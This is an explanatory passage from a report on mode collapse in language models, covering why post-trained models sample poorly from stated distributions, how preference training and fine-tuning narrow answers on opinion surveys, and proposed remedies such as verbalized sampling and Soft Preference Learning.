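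The base models did have some help, because they saw three worked examples, which they need in order to follow the format. The instruction-tuned models received only the request. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues gave one prompt to a series of models whose weights lay between the base and tuned versions:

θ = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the tuned one. In Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1, and to 0.519 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the change in weights. OLMo-2's first stage of post-training showed the same trend. Only the weights changed, so the prompt can't explain this increase.

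The pattern has exceptions. The base models did badly on both uneven five-option distributions. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 reproduced the 70/30 split with an error of only 0.02, which was better than its base model. The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, though the average result is clear for models of this size.

Newer and larger instruction-tuned models still have the problem, to varying degrees. Jang and colleagues repeated the plain request with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. The error was above 0.2 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, although every model could write an accurate list. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. Its average error on the five distributions was 0.29, compared with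 0.52 for GPT-4o. No base versions of these commercial models are available for comparison.

### Training a model to sample

If a short course of training can teach a model to sample, the model is capable of the task. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to do this. Before training, they told it that a coin lands on heads with a probability of 0.5%, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

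The small model's error differs from GPT-4o's because the small model favoured the wrong side of the coin. If it had always chosen the more likely side, "tails", it would have been almost exactly right. Changing the temperature can't correct this error, because it never changes which of two answers the model is more likely to give.

Arabi and colleagues also asked the model to name the distribution and its parameters for six common types of distribution, such as the binomial. It was right at least 90% of the time for five of the six, but the answers it produced were still far from the distributions it had identified.

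The error here is the total variation distance minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance with the same number of answers. On 100 distributions of types not used in training, the median error without training was 0.589. The best method that didn't involve training used the correct answer to choose an ideal temperature for each distribution, and it removed only 19% of the error. Untrained models with up to 8 billion weights did no better than the small one.

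Arabi and colleagues then trained the model with group relative policy optimisation, which judges each answer against its group's average. They could not simply reward the whole group for matching the distribution, because every answer would then get the same reward and none would be above or below average. They rewarded each answer x separately:

reward = 2 [ q(x) − f(x) ]

Here q(x) is the probability stated in the prompt and f(x) is the share of the other answers in the group that are also x. Suppose the target is 70/30 and a group of 64 contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers are also A, so its reward is 2(0.7 − 0.937) = −0.47. For each B, the reward is 2(0.3 − 0.048) = 0.50. Training therefore makes B more likely until B is common enough.

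After about one GPU-hour of training, the error had fallen by 79% on most of the training distributions and by 36% on the 100 distributions of unfamiliar types. The coin with a 0.5% chance of heads now landed on heads 4.1% of the time, which is still about eight times the correct rate but much closer than before.

In a second experiment, the prompts stated either the colours of balls in an urn or how people in various countries had answered opinion surveys. About 2.5 GPU-hours of training reduced the error on new prompts of these kinds by 80% to 92%. The training did not include a task about which books various groups would like to read, but it reduced the error on that task by 61% to 72%.

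The training had small side effects. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 2.1 points after the training on urns and opinions and hardly changed after the first experiment. Training the model directly on the correct probabilities matched the training distributions even better but lowered the MMLU score by 10 points. Arabi and colleagues had not tuned this more direct method to protect the model's other abilities, so the comparison favours their own method.

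These results show that even a model with 1.5 billion weights can learn to sample much more accurately, but the same training might not work on a model as collapsed as GPT-4o. If all 64 answers in a group are A, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a gap of 14 nats, a B would appear in only about one group in 19,000. Training on other prompts with more varied answers might still help.

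### Copying a split from the prompt

A second objection is that a description may show only that the model understood its prompt. A model can repeat a 70/30 split stated in the prompt without any stored knowledge of how opinions are distributed. To test for stored knowledge, researchers have to leave the distribution out of the prompt.

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o to estimate survey results, using 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew polls assembled by Santurkar and colleagues. They first used the standard method for simulating a survey, in which GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. They then asked GPT-4o, in a single call with no personas, what share of the public would choose each answer, and the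 average distance fell to 0.22.

The personas' answers hardly varied. Jang and colleagues ran 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times each, and 57 of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Many different people share a persona's six characteristics, and they disagree with one another, so a fixed answer leaves out their disagreement. A fixed answer would be reasonable if each persona stood for one person with settled opinions.

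The choice of personas doesn't explain the poor result. Personas with the characteristics of people who had actually answered each question gave a distance of 0.48, no better than before. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain it either. On the 25 questions for which GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, describing still gave a smaller error (0.34) than pooling the personas (0.49).

The survey results therefore partly answer the objection. GPT-4o could not have copied the distributions from the prompt, so it must have had some information about public opinion. But it may have learned some of the published Pew results directly, and a model could report that 40% of the public opposes a policy without being able to give their reasons.

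### Describing the opinions of particular groups

The single description covered the whole American public, whereas a persona prompt usually names a group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already tested how well models describe the answers of groups such as Democrats, Republicans, women and Black Americans. The questions came from American opinion polls, international opinion polls and the paper's own survey of which books people would like to read. Five models expressed each group's answers in up to three ways. They stated the percentages, wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or chose a single answer, for which the study used the probabilities of the answer tokens. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

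| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.363. By that standard, all five models had some information about the groups, but the token probabilities of the three OpenAI and Llama models scored worse than equal probabilities would have. Many older studies, including Santurkar and colleagues', relied on token probabilities, so they may have underestimated what the models had learned about a group, although they correctly measured what the models would answer.

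Part of the gap between the first two columns is unavoidable because thirty answers can only roughly approximate a distribution. Even a perfect sampler would have had an average error of 0.115. The gap still differed between models, as Opus's error was 44% higher for the 30 answers than for the percentages, while GPT-3.5's was only 9% higher.

Adjusting the temperature worked better here than Jang and colleagues' calculation might suggest. When Meister and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities after the fact, GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3's only fell from 0.495 to 0.469. Rescaling can help when the scores are in roughly the right order but too far apart, but not when the model favours the wrong answer.

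These averages also include prompts that gave the model the group's real answers to five similar questions. Those examples improved the simulated answers of every model except GPT-3.5, so the models' stored information was incomplete. When given only a group label, the models also relied on stereotypes. On average, 33% of Democrats in the book survey said they were very unlikely to read a given book, but only 13% of simulated Democrats did.

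People aren't very good at this task either. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the groups' answers to the American polls and the book survey. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Meister and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because earlier research had found that people are poor judges of what members of the other party think.

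### What collapse does to measurements of steerability

Mode collapse may help explain why some studies find that political prompts have large effects and others find almost none. When a study counts only a model's most probable answer, a small change in probability can look like a complete reversal, and a larger one can go unnoticed. A collapsed model causes the same distortion even when researchers sample its answers at temperature 1.

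Jang and colleagues recovered some of the hidden variation by randomly changing the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. None of these changes added information about anyone's opinions, but the distance between the pooled personas and the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only the spacing and punctuation had practically no effect.

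Shuffling the options brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to those in the polls, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. This suggests that the score didn't improve just because the answers became more even, since random noise would have blurred these differences. In Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers also moved closer to the distribution that the model gave when asked to describe public opinion, with the distance falling from 0.51 to 0.29. Ordinary persona prompts can therefore elicit at least some of what the model can describe, though a single fixed wording may never show it.

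The evidence is weaker for free-text answers. When Jang and colleagues asked four models open questions, such as what the country's most important problem was, rewording the question usually increased the variety of the answers. But some models already gave varied answers even when the wording stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named so many different problems that rewording the question slightly reduced the variety.

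### Verbalized sampling

Users don't need to train a model to use its ability to describe distributions. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang (not the Zhang of the probing studies) and colleagues proposed a method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers and their probabilities in one reply, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities."

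A user could ask in the same way for five answers, with probabilities, to the question of whether the government should cut the top tax rate. The request should specify whose answers the probabilities describe, since American voters, economists and the people who wrote the training text would all give different distributions.

On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an error of 0.23, nearly the same as the error of their own description prompt (0.22) and half that of the pooled personas. The similarity between the first two is unsurprising, because both prompts give the model the same task.

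Asking for probabilities may add little when the goal is just to get more varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers, using simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones after the plain request, 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B did slightly better when it gave probabilities (93.8% against 92.4%), but it also did worse with the original prompt than with the plain request. Most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from asking for many answers at once.

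The method also depends on how accurate the model's written probabilities are. In Arabi and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B often failed to produce a usable list, and its usable lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the distribution stated in the prompt. Even when they combined ten lists for each distribution, verbalized sampling removed only 12% of the error. This failure may be limited to small models, since Zhang's team tested commercial models and open models with at least 70 billion weights, and reported larger gains in larger models.

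## How does post-training narrow what a model says?

OLMo-2 got worse at sampling from a stated distribution at every stage of its post-training. The mathematics of preference training, the stage in which developers tune a model on raters' choices between answers, partly explains this. Even if this training works exactly as intended, it can make a model nearly certain to give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

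### From a 60% majority to 98%

Preference training rewards good responses and penalises drift from the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, and the sum runs over all possible responses y. The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability. It grows as the trained model π favours responses that the reference model π_ref rarely gives. Training maximises

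E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best possible model, take the candidate

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The second term reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum.

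The reward itself comes from the raters. Developers usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r_A − r_B) ) )

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of answering A over B are exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 57.7, times the reference model's. If the reference model gave both answers the same probability, the optimal model would answer A 98.3% of the time and B 1.7%.

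The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is small compared with the gain in reward. Moving A from 50% to 98.3% raises the average reward by about 0.20. The KL divergence is then about 0.61, so the penalty is only 0.06 when β is 0.1.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule. They first show that the best-fitting reward reproduces the raters' split, which makes exp(r) proportional to p, the share of raters who prefer the response. Substituting this into the formula for π* gives

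π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In practice β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. The reference model's own leaning offers little protection. If it had favoured B by four to one, a 60% majority for A would still have brought A to 93.5%.

The rule also applies to questions with more than two answers, if a single set of rewards can describe the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a model at the optimum would recommend lower taxes on the wealthy about once in 25 million answers.

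Developers could raise β. At β = 1, equal starting odds and a 60% majority would give a 60/40 split. But a high β also keeps the model close to the reference model, which is less well aligned with what people want (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Diverse Preference Optimization*).

The 98% is a prediction of what training would produce at the optimum, and real training may stop well short of that. Amplification can also be useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, a model should give that answer nearly always. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. But the formula treats a disagreement about tax the same way as a mistake in marking arithmetic. It also amplifies the majority among the raters,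 whose views may differ from the public's.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Post-training can narrow a model's answers even when raters are evenly split on what the answers say. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes a finding by Jiayi Zhang's team, which developed verbalized sampling. Annotators tend to favour responses that are more probable under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. This preference for conventional text is called typicality bias. More data won't remove it, because even a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will reproduce it.

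To see the effect, split the reward into a part for content and a part for familiarity:

r(x, y) = r_content(x, y) + c log π_ref(y | x)

The number c measures how much raters like familiar text, on the assumption that the reference model's probabilities track familiarity. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + c/β) exp( r_content(x, y) / β )

The exponent on π_ref is now greater than 1, so training sharpens the model's starting distribution. Suppose c and β are both 0.1 and raters have no preference about content. The exponent is then 2, and an 80/20 split between two answers becomes 94/6. With a 95/5 split, the less likely answer falls from 5% to about 0.3%. Typicality bias has no effect on two answers that start out equal, but it can make a position that few people wrote about much less likely.

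However, a preference for likely text doesn't show that raters mark down unusual political positions, since a writer can defend an unusual tax policy in conventional sentences.

### What happens to a political instruction

The same arithmetic suggests how preference training could weaken a prompt. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and that the instruction "answer as a conservative" multiplies the odds of B by ten. Before preference training, the instruction raises the probability of B from 50% to 91%.

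After training on the preferences of raters who favor A by 60 to 40, the odds of B without the instruction are 1 to 57.7. The instruction still multiplies those odds by ten, but this raises the probability of B only from 1.7% to about 15%. Reaching 91% would require multiplying the odds by 577. A study that recorded only the most probable answer would find a complete reversal before training and no effect afterwards, even though the instruction multiplied the odds by ten both times.

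This calculation assumes that the raters' preferences ignore the instruction. But the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the response, so it can reflect preferences that change with the instruction. Raters who see a request for a conservative answer may well prefer the response that complies. If 60% of them prefer B, training multiplies the odds of B by 57.7 when the prompt contains the instruction, instead of dividing them by that amount.

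| Probability of answer B | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 91% |
| After training, if raters ignore the instruction | 1.7% | 15% |
| After training, if raters reward compliance | 1.7% | 99.8% |

Preference training can therefore make a model almost unresponsive to prompting or extremely responsive to it, depending on which requests the raters saw and rewarded. This might help explain why an ideological label alone in the system prompt hardly shifted most of the models Bianchi and colleagues tested, while the Zagreb team's persona paragraphs shifted seven commercial models substantially. Neither team could inspect the companies' reward data, so this explanation remains untested.

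A model that complies this strongly can still imitate conservatives poorly. If 70% of real conservatives would answer B, a model that answers B 99.8% of the time is further from them (a total variation distance of 0.30) than the untrained model was without any instruction (0.20).

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The derivation covers only training against a reward or on raters' preferences, but post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage in Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, using 13 versions with 7 billion weights each. The Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Both went through fine-tuning on examples, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero versions, the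 developers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The team collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage in percentage points, with the base model at 100%.

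| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct each kept about a third of the base model's diversity, but they lost the rest at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss happened during fine-tuning, before any preference training. Its roughly 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained it on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. DPO then removed much of Instruct's remaining diversity.

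Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when a model loses diversity. No experiment changed only the number of source models, so the comparison makes this conclusion plausible but doesn't cleanly test it. However, the majority view among raters can't explain the largest single loss in the table, because no raters were involved at that stage.

The loss was larger on prompts about values. Think's diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics (unrelated to the audit method of the same name). It fell by 79% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its questions have correct answers, so only the PRISM result is relevant to legitimate disagreement.

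Even on PRISM, more similar answers can still take different sides. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. Think's answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different positions or inconsistency, and they don't identify which viewpoints disappeared.

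To test whether written reasoning itself pushes a model towards one answer, the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning and answer at once. Diversity did not meaningfully recover on any task, and accuracy dropped by 18% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 32% on geometry. The narrowing is therefore in the weights, and a user can't undo it by switching the reasoning off. These models don't usually skip their reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about a model that learned to answer directly from the start.

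Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers. A base model that gets half its sums wrong will produce more varied answers than one that gets nearly all of them right. The researchers therefore measured diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only correct answers. Any remaining loss would mean that post-training had narrowed the range of correct answers as well as removing errors.

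| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, the removal of wrong answers accounted for more than nine tenths of the apparent collapse in diversity. A question about the top rate of tax has no answer key, so the same calculation is impossible there, but part of the loss on PRISM could also come from the removal of rambling or irrelevant text. For PRISM prompts, another language model, acting as judge, preferred Think's and Instruct's answers over the base model's more than 80% of the time. It also preferred their stories more than 97% of the time, although the diversity of the stories had fallen by 63%.

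### Can reward alone cause the collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the average reward narrows a model even when several responses are equally good. A model is rewarded only for the responses it gives, so training reinforces common responses more often than rare ones. This account gives a smaller role to the KL penalty and the raters' majority than rival accounts do.

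Suppose a model gives two good responses with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a bad one with a probability of 0.2. The good responses earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each good response is 0.2 above average. The size of the update depends on this advantage multiplied by the response's probability, which gives 0.10 for the first good response and 0.06 for the second. The first response therefore gains more probability than the second, which makes the next update more unequal.

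Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only pushes back against this process and needs careful tuning. But at the optimum derived above, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so their argument applies best to training with no penalty or a very weak one.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, a much smaller loss than one might expect from the argument. But they solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, so the training may not have run long enough or changed the models enough to show the full effect.

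As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current group of answers, which cancels the advantage of being common. They tested this on a small grid with several equally good destinations. Ordinary training concentrated on one destination, while their method reached all of them. The distance to the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in a four-dimensional version of the grid.

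### Fine-tuning copies the spread of its examples

Fine-tuning a model on example answers trains it to match their distribution, so examples with little variety should lead the model to give answers with little variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They built training sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics and fine-tuned a model on each set. The models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider variety of topics.

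The researchers also had published models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories that began "Once upon a time". The stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among instruction-tuned models. One likely reason is that larger models fit their fine-tuning examples more closely. Asking for several stories at once increased the variety, but the instruction-tuned models' stories were still less varied than the base models'. Larger models can still be easier to steer, as the persona studies in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families found, even when their default output is more uniform.

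If fine-tuning copies the spread of its examples, it should also be able to widen a model's answers. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by comparing how often two answers to the same question match. For a set of answers with probabilities p(a), the chance of a match is

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

The researchers divide the model's C by the C of the people it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are too uniform, and one below 1 means that they are too varied. For example, if people split 60/40 on a question, their C is 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that splits 98.3/1.7 has a C of about 0.97, so its ratio is about 1.9.

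The team gave four small instruction-tuned models a description of a demographic group and questions from three opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 human answers from a survey, every model came within 10% of a ratio of 1 on that survey. Fine-tuning on very few examples could make a model's answers more uniform. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one American survey before it recovered.

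The two Gemma models wrote computer programs that resembled one another more than human solutions do, while the two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more than human solutions. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to 1. Small networks that the researchers trained from scratch on very little data in an artificial language also produced too much variety.

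These results contradict the idea that fine-tuned models are always too uniform. But the excess variety appeared only in code and artificial languages, so the results don't show that political answers are often too varied. The ratio also doesn't measure which answers a model gives. If 60% of people say "yes" and 40% say "no", a model with the opposite split has a perfect ratio of 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the human distribution must have about the right amount of variety, but a model with the right amount of variety isn't necessarily close to that distribution.

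The comparison with Olmo 3 is still useful because Skobelev and colleagues used the same basic method that reduced Think's diversity by 62%, but with examples from thousands of people instead of two models.

### Changing the preference training

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which changes the KL penalty. The penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

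The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the model gives responses that the reference model would find improbable in the statistical sense, that is, responses with a low probability under π_ref. The entropy H(π) is large when the model spreads its probability widely. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, which changes the optimum to

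π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p^(1/α)

With α = 1, equal starting odds and a 60% majority for A, the model answers A 60% of the time. In practice, the method worked best at settings between this proportional split and ordinary training, because very high values of α lowered the quality of the text. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the model answers A 88% of the time, compared with 98.3% under ordinary training.

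Doubling α has the same effect at the optimum as applying a temperature of 2 to whole responses, which keeps the best responses the most likely. The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time and can fill a text with nonsense. The researchers had versions of Mistral 7B write 32 free-text responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test, and another model rated how strongly each response agreed with the statement. Soft Preference Learning with α twice β gave about the same spread of ratings as DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and both gave a wider spread than ordinary DPO. The high-temperature DPO responses broke down into fragments, while the Soft Preference Learning responses mostly stayed readable. The experiment measured only how much the ratings varied, not whether they resembled the opinions of any real group.

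Soft Preference Learning also helped with hard mathematics problems, where a model benefits from trying different approaches. On one school-level test, a model trained with this method found a correct answer to 58.3% of the hard problems when given 128 attempts at each, compared with 48.8% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for DPO with a slightly raised temperature. Ordinary DPO did better on most easy and medium problems, and the advantage on hard problems became inconsistent when the researchers used a sampling method that discards very unlikely tokens.

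Lanchantin and colleagues keep the same penalty but change the pairs of answers used in training. DPO normally contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization, divides a pool of answers into good and bad ones and trains the model to prefer the most unusual good answer to the most common bad one. When asked to invent a random person, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method made the names, cities and occupations up to 45.6% more diverse than ordinary DPO did, and it increased the diversity of stories by 74.6%, with similar quality.

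In the first test, any valid name was a good answer. Political questions are harder for this method because it can promote an unusual answer only if the reward model has already scored that answer as good. If raters give a minority position low scores, it will not enter the pool of good answers.

Raters may also never see some positions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the answers they preferred with those of 21 language models. They looked for values on two scales, one from traditional (emphasising religion) to secular, and the other from survival (emphasising economic and physical security) to individualist. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English answers clustered around secular and individualist values, and matched only 41% of human preferences.

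Developers usually show raters up to four candidate answers, sampled independently. On average, such a set contained an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time, so raters who wanted those answers often couldn't choose them. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. These sets contained an answer with traditional values 60% of the time and one with survival values 53% of the time, although the request named neither. Models then learned preferences for each kind of value more successfully under all four adaptation methods the team used, including DPO and reinforcement learning. The team also used this approach to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

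### Adding labels from pre-training onwards

Springer and colleagues change training from the beginning. They separate what a response is about from how the model words it. If z stands for the subject matter, the probability of a response y after ordinary post-training is

P(y | x) = Σ R_post(z | x) Q_post(y | x, z)

R_post describes which subjects the fine-tuning examples cover, and Q_post describes how a good assistant writes about a given subject. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model both. The researchers want to keep Q_post but replace R_post with the much broader range of subjects from pre-training.

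One method inserts short labels into the pre-training text, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "LOCATION: Baghdad", so that the model learns to write a label before each passage. The fine-tuning examples also have labels, but nearly all of them are excluded from the training signal, so the model learns how to answer without learning to prefer the narrower set of labels in those examples. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes labels and then a response that fits them.

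In the largest model, with 2.5 billion weights, adding labels from the start of training closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost unchanged, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model answered without writing labels first. In a model with 1 billion weights, adding labels only during fine-tuning, after pre-training without them, recovered much less diversity than adding them from the start. The labels covered subjects, places and characters, and Springer and colleagues did not test whether labels for political positions would similarly preserve a range of views.

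## Does the assistant character persist when a model speaks in another voice?

Post-training narrows a model's range of answers and also gives it a character: by default, an instruction-tuned model writes as a helpful AI assistant. A persona prompt may replace that character, or the model may still write as the assistant, doing an impression of, say, a conservative. If the assistant's caution and opinions carry over into the impression, that could help explain why political prompts sometimes change a model's answers so little.

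Some prompts in effect ask the assistant to imitate someone. The survey prompt in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), for example, first tells the model that it is an AI assistant, then asks it to answer as if it were the person in a profile.

### An assistant imitating a voter

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. The models answered in free text as members of the general public and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, and another model sorted the replies into the poll's answer options. The post-trained models were further from the real results, with an average total variation distance of 0.37 to 0.46, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models. As a possible explanation, the paper suggests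 that the models may have to voice every simulated voter through the single character of the assistant, which would make the answers more alike.

Democrats and Republicans differed about twice as much in the post-trained models as in the poll, and only about 70% as much in the base models. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea, in which the assistant pulls every role back towards its own opinions, because that should make the two groups too similar in the post-trained models.

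Exaggerated differences between groups could come from an assistant doing an impression, but less varied answers would produce the same pattern without any assistant character. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would answer "yes", the distance between them is 0.2. A model that always gives each group's majority answer raises that distance to 1. Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention this simpler explanation and leave the question open.

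### Where the assistant sits among 275 roles

Researchers can look for the assistant character in a model's activations, much as the probing studies looked for political views. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still called itself an AI) and no role-play. For each role, the team averaged the activations over the answers that expressed the role.

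They analysed these averages with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was only 3% of the roles' full range away from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

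Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference between two averages:

v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation across fully played roles)

On the axis, "zealot" was among the five roles least similar to the default assistant in Gemma and Llama. The traits most similar to the default included "moderate" in Gemma and "diplomatic" in Llama. A fiercely partisan persona may therefore require a larger shift from a model's default than a mild one, although none of the main tests measured political answers.

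To see where the assistant character comes from, the team added the axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When completing texts that began "My job is to", the models then wrote more about supportive professions such as therapy and less about spiritual or religious purposes. The assistant seems to build on the helpful people whom the models learned to imitate in pre-training, who aren't a neutral sample of humanity.

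### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues' best evidence that the assistant can persist under a role comes from asking models to play 50 professional roles. Unsteered models typically accepted these roles but still identified as an AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made it ramble about freedom and making sense of the world.

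Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. But the test used questions like "Who are you?", which don't show whether a model's other answers change too. A model that calls itself an AI can still answer other questions as an economist would, and one that claims a Brazilian childhood can still answer them as the assistant would.

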